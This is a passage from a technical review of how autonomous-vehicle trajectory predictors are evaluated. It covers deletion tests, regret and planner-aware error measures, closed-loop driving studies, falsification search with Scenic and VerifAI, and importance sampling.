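Some evidence counts against this explanation. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted the irrelevant road users, the rate of overlaps with other road users rose slightly for five of their six models, including Wayformer, where it went from 18.7% to 19.4%. If their scoring also left out the deleted road users, having fewer road users to overlap with did not lower the rate in their study. However, the two studies measure collisions differently, so the comparison is not decisive. Running the models on the held-out scenes with all road users present would show the effect of scene choice. Counting only collisions with relevant road users, before and after deletion, would then show whether deletion made the forecasts themselves more or less likely to conflict with traffic.

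### The quality and stability scores

Navarro and colleagues combine five error measures into two scores. For each measure, they divide a reference model's error by the tested model's error, once on ordinary scenes and once on held-out scenes:

score = mean over measures of √(ratio on ordinary scenes × ratio on held-out scenes)

The quality score uses the Naive model as its reference, and the stability score uses a model of the same design as the tested one, trained and tested on a random split of the scenes. A value above 1 means the tested model did better than the reference.

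In the BackgroundAgents test, Wayformer had the best quality score, 3.10, despite doing worse than the Naive model on collisions. The score is an average of ratios, which were about 4.5 for minFDE but only 0.66 for collisions. Wayformer's stability score of 0.92 combined about 0.87 for minFDE, 1.14 for collisions, and values near or below 0.87 for the other measures. The fall in collisions therefore raised its stability score, even though deleting potential obstacles may have caused that fall.

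The stability score also compares separately trained copies, and Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per test. In another test, which held out unusual road layouts, the Naive model's minFDE averaged about 8.0 m across ordinary and held-out scenes, weighted by each group's share of the dataset, compared with about 10.6 m under the random division. Both tests divide the same pool of scenes, so most of this difference probably comes from training. The model's stability score of 1.19 on unusual layouts is therefore weak evidence that it performs well on them.

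### Does an irrelevant road user carry no information?

The deletion tests assume that a forecast should stay the same when irrelevant road users are removed. Roelofs and colleagues asked their labellers who would influence a driver, but a road user can provide information without influencing the driver, as the car in the next lane does in the earlier red-light example. That car's behaviour adds little if the predictor already receives the state of the light. If the sensors cannot detect the light, the car may be the best available evidence of the light's state, and a predictor that ignored it would be worse.

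Similarly, parked cars show where the edge of the road is, which is useful if the map is missing or out of date. Roelofs and colleagues gave their models a detailed map, so a model that lost track of the road when the parked cars disappeared was relying on them too much.

The labels can also miss road users that influence the ego vehicle. In a queue of five cars, Roelofs and colleagues expected labellers to mark only the car directly in front of the ego vehicle, although braking by the first car could eventually make the ego vehicle brake. Road users may also matter only as a group. If two pedestrians block the way, the vehicle can drive on only when both are removed.

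Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, measured such effects in a simulated crowd of 8 to 18 people. A simulation can run again without some of them, so the researchers could compare the paths directly:

ℰ_R = average distance between the ego's path with everyone present and its path without the group R

The "ego", the simulated person whose path the model predicts, often moved differently after more than two others were removed, even though none of them had mattered individually. Labels for individuals therefore cannot guarantee that deleting a whole group leaves the true future unchanged. These were simulated pedestrians following an avoidance rule, so the result does not show how often this happens in traffic.

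Rahimi and colleagues found that most recent predictors could already partly handle the removal of people with no influence, but had trouble with influence that passed through a third person. A fairer deletion test would remove only a few road users at a time, so that the true future is less likely to change. Testers can also check each changed forecast against the road layout. A predicted right turn where there is no side road is wrong whether or not the deleted cars carried information.

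## Failure by consequence for the vehicle's driving

A consequential failure is a prediction error that leads the planner to choose a worse action than it would have chosen with a correct prediction. For example, predicting that a car will turn right where there is no side road is an error, but it has no consequence if the ego vehicle would have driven the same way without that prediction. To apply this definition, a tester has to know what the planner did and estimate what it would have done with a correct prediction.

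### The left turn, second by second

When the oncoming car sets off, the ego vehicle is 36 m from the conflict point and driving at 12 m/s. The predictor updates its forecasts several times a second, so it will eventually predict the turn, and the consequence depends on when it does. An ego vehicle that is t seconds from the conflict point at its current speed v can stop there by braking steadily at v/(2t).

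| Time left when the forecast is corrected | Distance left | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 36 m | 2 m/s² |
| 2 s | 24 m | 3 m/s² |
| 1 s | 12 m | 6 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 6 m | 12 m/s² |

Suppose the ego vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² in an emergency and therefore needs 12 m to stop. If the predictor corrects itself 2 seconds before the conflict point, the only consequence is that passengers feel firmer braking than they would have with a correct forecast from the start. With 1 second left, the vehicle has to make an emergency stop with no room to spare. With half a second left, it can't stop in time and reaches the conflict point at 8.5 m/s (about 31 km/h). Whether the cars collide then depends on where the other car is. These figures ignore the short delay before the brakes act, which makes every case slightly worse.

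The first forecast and its displacement error are the same in all four cases, but the consequences range from slightly firmer braking to a possible crash.

The effect of a prediction error depends on the planner as much as on the timing. Suppose the true probability of the turn was 0.40 and the predictor gave 0.05. A planner that follows only the most probable path keeps its speed with either number, and one that slows down whenever the probability exceeds 0.01 slows down with either number. But a planner that slows down above 0.20 would brake early if given the true probability, and does not brake when given the predicted one.

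"Correct forecast" also has two meanings. It can mean a forecast of what happened, in which case the predictor should have been certain of the turn, or a forecast with the true probabilities. If one driver in twenty turns at such junctions, the predictor's 0.05 was correct in the second sense. Most of the scores below use the first meaning because a recording contains the outcome but not its probability.

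### Weighting errors by their influence on the plan

The most direct way to measure consequences is to run the planner once with the predicted futures and once with the true ones, then compare the two plans. An earlier measure, Planning KL Divergence, makes a similar comparison for object detectors. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, object that such a score depends on one planner. They argue that it is of little use to anyone with a different planner, that it favours predictors whose output suits the one used for scoring, and that a poor result may come from the planner rather than the predictor.

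They propose using a cost function instead. A cost function gives each situation a number that rises with, for example, nearness to other road users, distance from the lane centre and hard steering. Different planners can minimise the same function in different ways. Their score multiplies each road user's error by a weight:

weighted error = (1/|A|) · Σₐ f(a, |∇c|) · error(a)

Here A is the set of road users, error(a) is any ordinary error such as ADE, and |∇c| is the sensitivity, meaning how much the cost c changes when a predicted position shifts slightly. The function f turns sensitivities into weights.

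In a simple simulation, they compared two forecasts of a vehicle approaching the ego vehicle head-on. Both had the same displacement errors. One veered into the ego vehicle's path and had a sensitivity of 0.90, while the other steered away and had a sensitivity of 0.21. The vehicle's true path had a sensitivity of 0.57. They used the weight

f = 1 + max(0, sensitivity of the forecast − sensitivity of the true path)

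which gives 1.33 for the forecast that veers in and 1 for the one that steers away. (They report a 25% difference, which is how much lower the smaller score is.)

This weight increases the penalty for false alarms but not for missed dangers. The forecast in which the approaching vehicle steers away makes that vehicle look less dangerous than it is, yet gets no extra penalty. The left-turn forecast would probably get no extra penalty either, because a car predicted to wait influences the plan less than one that turns. The other suggested weights also use the sensitivity at the predicted position, so they can underrate a danger that the predictor placed somewhere harmless.

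The fuller version of this work, *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021), learns the cost function from human driving. It chooses the weights that best explain how people drove in 128 nuScenes scenes. Plans made with this function stayed close to the human paths, with an average largest error of 0.59 m along one axis and 0.66 m along the other. Without any predictions, these errors were only about 4 cm larger. The learned weight on other road users' present distance was 11.9, compared with 0.24 on their predicted distance. Predictions therefore had little influence on the function, even though it is used to measure how much they matter.

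The weights still provide information that a plain average would lose. The road users nearest to the ego vehicle often had little influence on its plan, since many were pedestrians on the pavement. Trajectron++'s most probable forecasts were most accurate for the vehicles that influenced the plan most, which is encouraging.

### Comparing the cost with what the planner expected

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a monitor that runs while the vehicle is driving. Before each step, it samples M possible futures from the predictor and calculates what each would cost the ego vehicle. It sorts these costs from lowest to highest, ĉ¹ to ĉᴹ. When the moment arrives, it calculates the actual cost c* and raises an alarm if

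c* ≥ ĉᴹ⁻ⁿ

where n is a whole number that the designer chooses. The failure it tries to detect is an actual cost in the top share p of the predicted costs, for example the top 5%.

Suppose the predictor forecasts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane. If the car moves into the ego vehicle's lane instead, the cost rises and the monitor raises an alarm. If it moves the same distance away from the ego vehicle, the forecast is just as wrong, but the cost falls and the monitor raises no alarm. In the left-turn example, if the predictor gives the turn a probability of 0.05, the cost of the turn is among the top 5% of predicted costs, so a monitor set to p = 0.05 should treat the turn as a failure. If the predictor gives it a probability of 0.40, the cost would usually fall outside the top 5%, because the turn already accounts for a large share of the predicted costs.

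The monitor does not detect forecasts that are too pessimistic. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that another car will turn, the ego vehicle brakes unnecessarily. The actual cost is then lower than expected, so the monitor flags nothing, even though the error made the drive worse.

Farid and colleagues also derive limits on the monitor's mistakes:

false alarms ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ (M choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ⁱ

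missed failures ≤ Σᵢ₌ₙ₊₁ᴹ (M choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ⁱ

The two limits add up to 1, so when one is low the other must be high. With 60 samples, p = 0.05 and n = 0, the limit is 4.6% for false alarms and 95.4% for missed failures. Farid and colleagues attribute this trade-off to their analysis rather than to the monitor, which they found had low rates of both errors in practice. In their experiments on nuScenes and nuPlan, the monitor separated harmful prediction failures from other cases better than the alternatives they tried.

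These limits describe only how well M samples represent the predictor's distribution of costs, and they hold even if that distribution is badly wrong.

### Regret

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, compare the action the vehicle took with the best one it could have taken, given what the other road users actually did:

regret = maxₐ R(a, h) − R(â, h)

Here h is the others' actual behaviour, â is the action taken, a runs over the possible actions, and R is the planner's reward function, in which higher values are better.

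Suppose that in the left turn, the reward is 0 for keeping speed past a waiting car, −1 for braking, and −100 for a collision. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and the car turns and hits it, the regret is −1 − (−100) = 99. If the ego vehicle brakes and the car waits, the regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Unlike the monitor of Farid and colleagues, regret counts needless braking.

Regret needs a reward function, which some learned planners don't have. Nakamura and colleagues also doubt that equal differences in reward are equally bad in different situations. In one of their simulations, the predictor expected a stopped truck to move off, and the ego vehicle changed lanes and crashed. In another, the ego vehicle swerved hard to avoid traffic at a junction. The regrets were almost the same, at 11.4 and 11.7, although they considered the first decision much worse. They therefore replaced the rewards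 with probabilities:

generalized regret = maxₐ P(a | h) − P(â | h)

For a planner with a reward function R, P(a | h) is proportional to e^R(a, h). For a learned planner, P(a | h) is the probability the planner would give action a if it knew the others' behaviour h. The two scenes now scored 0.56 and 0.34.

Converting rewards to probabilities makes the result depend on the scale of the rewards. With only the two actions in the left-turn example, the collision has a generalized regret of about 1 and the needless braking 0.46, so the collision counts as about twice as bad as the braking, compared with 99 times under plain regret. If one driver in twenty makes the turn, generalized regret favours always keeping speed, with an average of 0.05 against 0.44 for always braking. Plain regret favours braking, with an average of 0.95 against 4.95 for keeping speed. Dividing all three rewards by 100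 makes generalized regret favour braking too. This dependence on scale matters less for finding scenes worth examining, which is how Nakamura and colleagues use the measure, than it would for choosing between predictors.

Both versions change the ego vehicle's action but keep the other road users' behaviour fixed. In reality, the oncoming driver might have stopped halfway on seeing the ego vehicle brake. Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the planner chooses the best action for the forecast it receives. If it doesn't, regret also includes the planner's mistakes.

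Nakamura and colleagues' main experiment used 96 simulated scenes of 20 seconds, with AgentFormer as the predictor and a reward-based planner. For each measure, they selected the 20 highest-scoring scenes. Only 35% of the scenes selected by displacement error were also selected by regret, compared with about 21% expected for two random sets of 20. In one scene with a large displacement error but low regret, most of the error came from AgentFormer repeatedly predicting that a distant vehicle would change lanes. The monitor of Farid and colleagues flagged all 96 scenes. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulated drivers behaved too differently from those in the training data, which made the expected rewards unreliable.

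Retraining the predictor on the 20 high-regret scenes available for training reduced the total cost of collisions from 10.8 to 3.8 in the difficult scenes among those held out from the start. Retraining on 20 random scenes reduced it to 7.2, and retraining on all 76 reduced it to 1.2. High regret seems to identify useful training examples, but there were only three difficult held-out scenes.

The scores differ in what a tester has to know about the planner:

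| Score | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Comparison of two plans | The planner itself |
| Planner-aware weighting | A cost function, which can represent many planners |
| Monitor of Farid and colleagues | A cost function and the ego vehicle's planned actions |
| Regret | The planner's reward function and a set of alternative actions |
| Generalized regret | The same, or the probabilities a learned planner gives to different actions |

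### What closed-loop tests found

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Phong Tran and colleagues, 2023), an early closed-loop study, combines safety, comfort and efficiency into a measure of driving performance. Later researchers have adopted that measure and cite the study as evidence that displacement errors do not account for the planner's decisions.

Bouzidi and colleagues selected 50 interactive nuPlan scenes, each 15 seconds long, in which the ego vehicle and another road user would at some point have reached a conflict point within 3 seconds of each other. None of the learned predictors had been trained on nuPlan. The "mini" models are cut-down versions, and the oracle gives the planner the recorded futures. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene in which the ego vehicle is at fault for a collision.

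| Predictor | Final error of closest path | Score, single-path planner | Collisions | Score, contingency planner | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 1.95 m | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 1.99 m | 0.693 | 10% | 0.836 | 4% |
| MTR | 2.20 m | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 2.31 m | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| AutoBot | 2.47 m | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
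| AutoBot-Mini | 2.59 m | 0.580 | 14% | 0.805 | 4% |
| Simple motion rule | 8.22 m or 4.00 m | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

The simple rule has two errors because one version predicts a single path at constant velocity and the other predicts six.

The single-path planner caused collisions in six of the 50 scenes even with perfect forecasts, so better prediction could not have prevented them. It also caused collisions in six scenes with MTR's forecasts. Switching to the contingency planner, which keeps several plans ready, raised the score for every predictor by between 0.05 and 0.23.

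The ranking of predictors also changed with the planner. With the single-path planner, the simple rule tied for the best score after the oracle, despite having the most collisions, but it had the worst score with the contingency planner. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that only a sufficiently sophisticated planner can make full use of an advanced predictor. The single-path planner discards five of the six predicted paths, so it gains nothing from a predictor's coverage of unlikely manoeuvres.

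The AutoBot models did much worse than the others with the single-path planner, though their prediction errors were only slightly larger. A likely cause is that their forecasts changed more from one moment to the next. When the most probable path keeps switching, a planner that follows only that path keeps changing its plan. Bouzidi and colleagues measured how far the predicted endpoint moved between consecutive forecasts and divided this by the road user's speed. AutoBot scored 5.5 and AutoBot-Mini 6.1, compared with 2.6 to 3.2 for the other learned models.

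The differences between individual models are less certain, because each scene accounts for two percentage points. With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini had one collision and MTR had four. Since a collision sets the score to zero, three fewer collisions could raise the average by up to 0.06, which is more than the 0.032 gap between the two models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the smaller model is better, though it is good evidence that the planner matters and that small differences in error don't guarantee better driving.

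### A score that rewards variety in dangerous scenes

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, looked for a score that would follow driving performance more closely. They argue that accuracy is enough on a quiet motorway, but that at a busy junction the planner also needs to know what else could happen. Their score, ED-Eva, combines the two:

score = P_c · spread + (1 − P_c) · (−error)

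A neural network estimates P_c, the probability that the scene is critical. The researchers measure the spread of the predicted positions at each time step by fitting an ellipse to them and taking a number proportional to its area.

The study tested three predictors with one planner on 9,059 nuScenes scenes, using the measure of driving performance from Tran and colleagues. Across the scenes, the correlation between ED-Eva and driving performance was 0.22 for MTR, 0.27 for AutoBot and 0.18 for Wayformer. The correlations for ADE, with its sign reversed so that higher meant more accurate, were −0.34, −0.37 and −0.40 respectively.

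The ADE result implies that the ego vehicle tended to drive worse in scenes where the forecasts were more accurate. Differences between the scenes may explain this. On a slow, crowded street, driving is difficult but forecast errors are small because nobody moves far, while on a fast, open road driving is easy and errors are larger. Each correlation compares scenes for a single predictor, so none of them shows which predictor would make the vehicle drive best, which is the question Da and colleagues set out to answer.

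ED-Eva itself correlates only weakly with driving performance, accounting for 3% to 7% of the variation. Its formula also adds an area to a distance, so changing from metres to feet would change their relative weight. When P_c is close to 1, accuracy hardly affects the score, so a predictor could score well at a dangerous junction by spreading its predicted paths widely, even if none matched what the oncoming car did. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to what a vehicle could physically reach, but this would remove only the most extreme cases.

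### Errors in the ego vehicle's own path

Two studies from 2026 concern forecasts of the ego vehicle's path. They are less direct evidence about forecasts of other road users, but they show how errors build up once a vehicle acts on its forecasts.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares published results for systems that plan the ego vehicle's path. The open-loop error is the distance between the planned path and a reference path, and the closed-loop score comes from short routes in the CARLA simulator. Across seven systems, those with smaller errors tended to drive better, as expected, but the rank correlation of −0.36 was not significant (p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 m, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.7, while Hydra-NeXt had the highest score, 65.9, with an error of 0.92 m.

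With only seven systems, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study can't rule out a moderate relation. An open-loop score based on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. This suggests that open-loop tests can be informative if they measure something relevant to driving, although the eight systems also differed in their sensors and training data.

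SafeDrive, one system in that comparison, did best on all three safety measures but ranked fifth in closed-loop driving. The study attributes this ranking to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, according to the study, the version of the driving score used for this comparison records slow driving separately.

Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, trained a model to recover from its own errors. During training, the simulated ego vehicle followed the model's predicted path for two seconds and usually ended up slightly off the recorded path. The model then had to predict a way back. Half of the surrounding road users reacted to the ego vehicle, and the rest replayed their recorded movements. In the test, all other road users replayed their recorded movements, and the ego vehicle followed the model's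 most confident path for six seconds.

When the model made a new prediction every second, this training reduced the share of runs with a collision from 2.74% to 2.00% on nuScenes and from 10.13% to 2.08% at a busy Frankfurt intersection recorded by drone. When it made only one prediction for all six seconds, as in an open-loop test, the two versions had almost equal collision rates, at 2.98% and 2.91% on nuScenes and 1.43% and 1.31% in Frankfurt, so a single forecast would not have revealed the difference. On nuScenes, the two versions' distance from the recorded path was also practically the same at every replanning rate, so displacement error would not have revealed it either.

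The reactive traffic contributed less than the paper's title suggests. Training with only replayed traffic had already reduced the collision rate on nuScenes to 2.24%, so most of the improvement there came from practising recovery.

### Do only consequences matter?

These results make it tempting to drop the other definitions of failure and count only consequences. The argument has four steps:

1. A predictor's purpose is to help the planner choose an action.
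2. A forecast can affect safety, comfort or travel time only through that action.
3. An error that doesn't lead to a worse action therefore does no harm.
4. Only harmful errors are failures.

The first two steps are hard to dispute for a vehicle with a separate predictor and planner. The third follows from them, but only for one drive with one planner. The fourth step is the weak point, because a predictor can fail without affecting the drive. A smoke alarm with a flat battery has failed even if there is no fire, because its owner needs to know how it will behave when there is one. Similarly, a tester needs to know how a predictor will behave when its errors matter, even if they were harmless in this drive.

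A cautious planner can hide such errors. At 6 m/s, the ego vehicle needs only 3 m to stop, so a planner that approaches every junction at that speed can cope with almost any forecast of the oncoming car. In the experiment by Bouzidi and colleagues, the contingency planner had collisions in 4% of scenes with both the simple motion rule and Wayformer-Mini. The simple rule's poorer forecasts reduced the vehicle's average speed from 8.3 m/s to 7.9 m/s and its score from 0.836 to 0.748.

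Slow driving can count as a consequence of bad forecasts if they make the planner slow down and better ones would let it drive faster. But if a planner drives slowly through every junction whatever the forecast, a correct forecast would not have changed its behavior. By definition, none of the prediction errors are then consequential, and the predictor appears faultless until somebody installs a faster planner.

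The dependence on the planner need not be a problem for a company choosing a predictor for one vehicle, because it can test the predictor with the planner it intends to use and repeat the test when either changes. A public ranking is not tied to one planner, so it could report results with several, as Bouzidi and colleagues did, or use a general cost function, as Ivanovic and Pavone propose. A general cost function makes the ranking less dependent on one planner, but it measures how much an error could influence a plan rather than whether the vehicle drove worse.

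Judging single cases by their outcome would also often reward the worse predictor, because outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose again that one driver in twenty turns. A predictor that gives the turn a probability of zero will cause no harm at 19 out of 20 junctions, while one that correctly gives it 0.05 may still be followed by a crash at the twentieth. Even the best decision can look like a mistake in hindsight. With the rewards used above, braking is right on average, but it has a regret of 1 every time the other car waits.

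It takes many cases to average out the luck. At 14 such junctions, there is about an even chance that no driver turns, in which case the predictor that rules out the turn has a perfect record. A test with 50 junctions would contain two or three turns on average, and the outcome of each could depend on whether the predictor corrected itself 1 second or half a second before the conflict point.

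## Searching for failures and counting them

If one waiting driver in twenty turns across the ego vehicle's path, a tester has to simulate about 20 ordinary junctions to see one turn. Falsification speeds up testing by using a program to search for concrete scenarios in which a system breaks a stated requirement. Each such scenario is a counterexample, and the counterexample rate is the number of counterexamples divided by the number of scenarios tried. This rate depends on which scenarios the program tried, so it can be far higher than the share of real encounters in which the system would fail.

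*A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (Indaheng, Kim and colleagues, 2021) applies falsification to a motion predictor. A program in the scenario language Scenic defines the parameter ranges, and the VerifAI toolkit chooses values from them. The CARLA simulator then runs each concrete scenario, and VerifAI scores the results.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical Scenic program. The program picks a four-way junction at random, places the ego vehicle and another car on lanes leading into it, and gives the other car a speed between 7 and 10 m/s. The scenario is interactive because the ego vehicle brakes whenever something comes within a safety distance, set between 10 and 20 m.

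A test of a predictor then repeats these steps:

1. VerifAI chooses a value from each range in the Scenic program.
2. CARLA simulates the concrete scenario and records everyone's movements.
3. The platform gives the predictor two seconds of these movements and keeps the next 1.5 seconds as the reference future.
4. It subtracts each error from its limit to get a score. With a limit of 1 m, a final error of 0.7 m scores 0.3 and a final error of 1.4 m scores −0.4.
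5. If any score is negative, VerifAI stores the run as a counterexample. It uses the scores to choose the next values.

The forecasts do not steer the ego vehicle, so this is an open-loop test. Users can supply their own scores, so a search could target any of the kinds of failure described so far, such as the wrong car going first or high regret.

### Ranking the requirements

When a system has to meet several requirements, the search needs a way to decide which of two failures is worse. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, use a rulebook, a diagram in which an arrow from metric A to metric B means that A matters more. Lower scores are worse. Run x₁ is a worse failure than run x₂, written ρ(x₁) ≻ ρ(x₂), under this condition:

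for every metric i with ρᵢ(x₂) < ρᵢ(x₁), there is a more important metric j with ρⱼ(x₁) < ρⱼ(x₂)

Here ρᵢ(x) is the score of run x on metric i. Suppose a tester scores a predictor on the order of two cars and on its final error, and ranks order above error. The score for order is the probability the predictor gave to the order that occurred, minus 0.5. The limit for the final error is 1 m.

| Run | Probability given to the true order | Score for order | Final error | Score for error |
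|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 m | 0.2 |
| x₂ | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5 m | −4 |

Run x₁ is the worse failure because it scores lower on the metric that matters more. If the tester had not ranked the metrics, neither run would be worse than the other, and the search would keep both.

Viswanadha and colleagues tested a failure search on an ego vehicle that had to stay at least 5 m from each of five other vehicles at a junction. The search found violations of all five requirements when they were ranked by priority and five simulations ran in parallel, and of four when they were not ranked.

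### The bandit sampler

VerifAI can choose values with a method that statisticians developed for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far risks overlooking a better one. The sampler splits each range into buckets, treats each bucket as a machine, and calculates

Q_j = μ̂_j + √(2 · ln t / T_j)

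where μ̂_j is the share of runs in bucket j that were counterexamples, T_j is the number of runs in that bucket and t is the number of runs so far. The next run uses the bucket with the highest Q. (One sentence by Viswanadha and colleagues has the sampler minimise Q, but their algorithm takes the maximum, which is what the method requires.)

Suppose the oncoming driver in the left-turn scenario turns if the gap is longer than a threshold between 2 and 5 seconds. After 20 runs, the search has reached this state:

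| Threshold | Runs | Counterexamples | μ̂ | Second term | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 s | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| 3–4 s | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| 4–5 s | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The next run goes to the 4–5 second bucket. That bucket has produced no counterexample, but three runs are too few to dismiss it. If this run also passes, the bucket's Q drops to 1.23 and the search moves to the 3–4 second bucket.

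In tests on seven driving scenarios, the bandit sampler found more counterexamples than a sampler that spread its values evenly. It found slightly fewer than VerifAI's older cross-entropy sampler, which concentrates on regions where it has already found failures, but the bandit sampler explored the ranges more widely.

The bandit sampler chooses the bucket for each variable separately, so it may not detect failures that depend on a combination of variables. Suppose a predictor fails only when the ego vehicle is fast and the gap is short, or when the ego vehicle is slow and the gap is long. Every bucket may then contain the same share of failures, so the sampler cannot learn which buckets to favor, although half of the combinations are dangerous.

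### LaneGCN in five scenarios

Indaheng and colleagues tested LaneGCN, which had come first in an Argoverse forecasting competition. Its developers had trained it on more than 300,000 recorded scenes, and Indaheng and colleagues did not retrain it. They wrote a library of 25 Scenic programs, based partly on American crash statistics, and used five of them:

1. The ego vehicle waits at a three-way junction for a crossing car, then turns right.
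2. The ego vehicle turns left at a three-way junction while a crossing car drives straight on.
3. A car behind the ego vehicle changes lanes, overtakes and returns to its lane.
4. The ego vehicle drives straight through a four-way junction and an oncoming car turns left across its path.
5. The ego vehicle turns right at a four-way junction while an oncoming car turns left into the same road.

Each program produced 120 runs, with 30 forecasts starting at each of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds into the simulation. LaneGCN predicted six paths for one road user over 1.5 seconds. A run was a counterexample if the smallest average error (minADE) exceeded 0.1 m or the smallest final error (minFDE) exceeded 1 m. The miss criterion also used a 1 m limit, so it duplicated the test on the final error.

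| Scenario | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | Counterexample rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Right turn after a crossing car | 0.037 m | 0.15 m | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.58 |
| 2. Left turn near a crossing car | 0.044 m | 0.19 m | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.54 |
| 3. Overtaking | 0.081 m | 0.39 m | 0.034 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 4. Oncoming car turns left | 0.13 m | 0.74 m | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 5. Both turn into the same road | 0.19 m | 1.1 m | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

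The counterexample rate alone makes the overtaking scenario look fairly difficult, because most of the failed runs exceeded only the limit on average error. The rate of 0.24 over 120 runs is about 29 counterexamples, and the miss rate of 0.034 is about four misses. In the other 25 or so, at least one predicted path ended within 1 m of the car's true position, but the average error exceeded 0.1 m, roughly the width of a painted lane line. Without the limit on average error, the counterexample rate would fall to 0.034.

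The same change would hardly affect the two scenarios with an oncoming left turn, where the rates would fall from 0.36 to 0.31 and from 0.51 to 0.49. In these scenarios, all six of LaneGCN's paths often ended more than 1 m from the car after 1.5 seconds. If the error kept growing at a steady rate, it would reach Argoverse's usual limit of 2 m at 3 seconds, so these cases would probably count as misses by that standard too.

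The strict limit of 0.1 m on average error can catch mistakes that the test on final error misses. If a car sets off from rest at 0.8 m/s², it covers only 0.9 m in 1.5 seconds. A forecast that the car will stay still passes the test on final error, even though it misses the start of the turn. Its average error is about 0.3 m, so it fails under the strict limit. But the strict limit also catches trivial errors, and the failure rate doesn't separate them from real mistakes.

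Indaheng and colleagues suggest that LaneGCN did worse on left turns because the movements are more complex, whereas the cars in the other scenarios drive nearly straight or change lanes. They also point out that in scenario 5 the ego vehicle turns too, which may matter because its past movements are part of the model's input. The results fit this explanation, but each type of interaction has only one program, and the programs differ in road layout. The rates also pool four starting moments, so a rate of 0.36 could come from moderate difficulty at all four or from repeated failure at the one when the turn begins.

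The diversity score measures how widely the search spread its values:

diversity = 2 · Σᵢ σᵢ / Σᵢ Lᵢ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the values observed for variable i and Lᵢ is the length of its range. It is 0 if every run uses the same values and 1 if half the runs sit at each end of every range. Values spread evenly over a range of length L have a standard deviation of L/√12, which gives a score of 0.58.

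The observed scores of 0.45 to 0.58 are thus close to what even sampling would produce, likely in part because there were few runs. If each batch of 30 was a separate search with five buckets per variable, each bucket got about six runs, and the second term of Q was about 1.06. The share of counterexamples can differ by at most 1 between buckets, so the search was still mostly exploring. The sampler probably did little to raise the counterexample rates in this experiment, except perhaps in the overtaking scenario, which had the lowest diversity.

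The diversity score can be high even when the failures are similar, because its definition does not restrict the values to those of counterexamples. The score also adds quantities with different units. In the program printed by Chang and colleagues, the safety distance has a range of 10 m, the other car's speed a range of 3 m/s, and braking strength a range of 0.5. If a search spread the distance and speed evenly but never varied the braking, the score for these three variables would fall only from 0.58 to 0.56.

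### From counterexample rate to failure probability

The failure probability is how often a system would fail if scenarios occurred as often as they do on the road. Suppose tight gaps make up 1% of encounters, and a predictor fails in 20% of them and in 0.1% of all other encounters. Its failure probability is

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

A search that draws tight gaps in 80% of its runs would report

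0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.001 ≈ 0.16, or 16%.

Both figures are correct for the same predictor, but they measure different things. A second search that drew tight gaps half the time would produce a counterexample rate of 10%, so rates from different searches cannot be used to compare two predictors.

*Research on the Physics–Intelligence Hybrid Theory Based Dynamic Scenario Library Generation* reports that a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking had accidents in 5% of runs when the program mostly chose critical scenarios. When the program drew scenarios uniformly from the whole set, the rate was 0.04%, or 125 times lower. Neither figure is the probability of failure in real traffic, where some scenarios occur more often than others.

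Importance sampling corrects for the search's choices. As *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) explains, the tester deliberately draws more dangerous scenarios and then weights each result by a likelihood ratio:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) · Σᵢ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes, p(xᵢ) is how likely scenario xᵢ is on the road, and q(xᵢ) is how likely the search was to draw it. In the example, a tight gap has a weight of 0.01/0.80 = 0.0125 and any other encounter has a weight of 0.99/0.20 = 4.95. The estimate is then

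0.80 × 0.20 × 0.0125 + 0.20 × 0.001 × 4.95 ≈ 0.003,

which recovers the 0.3%.

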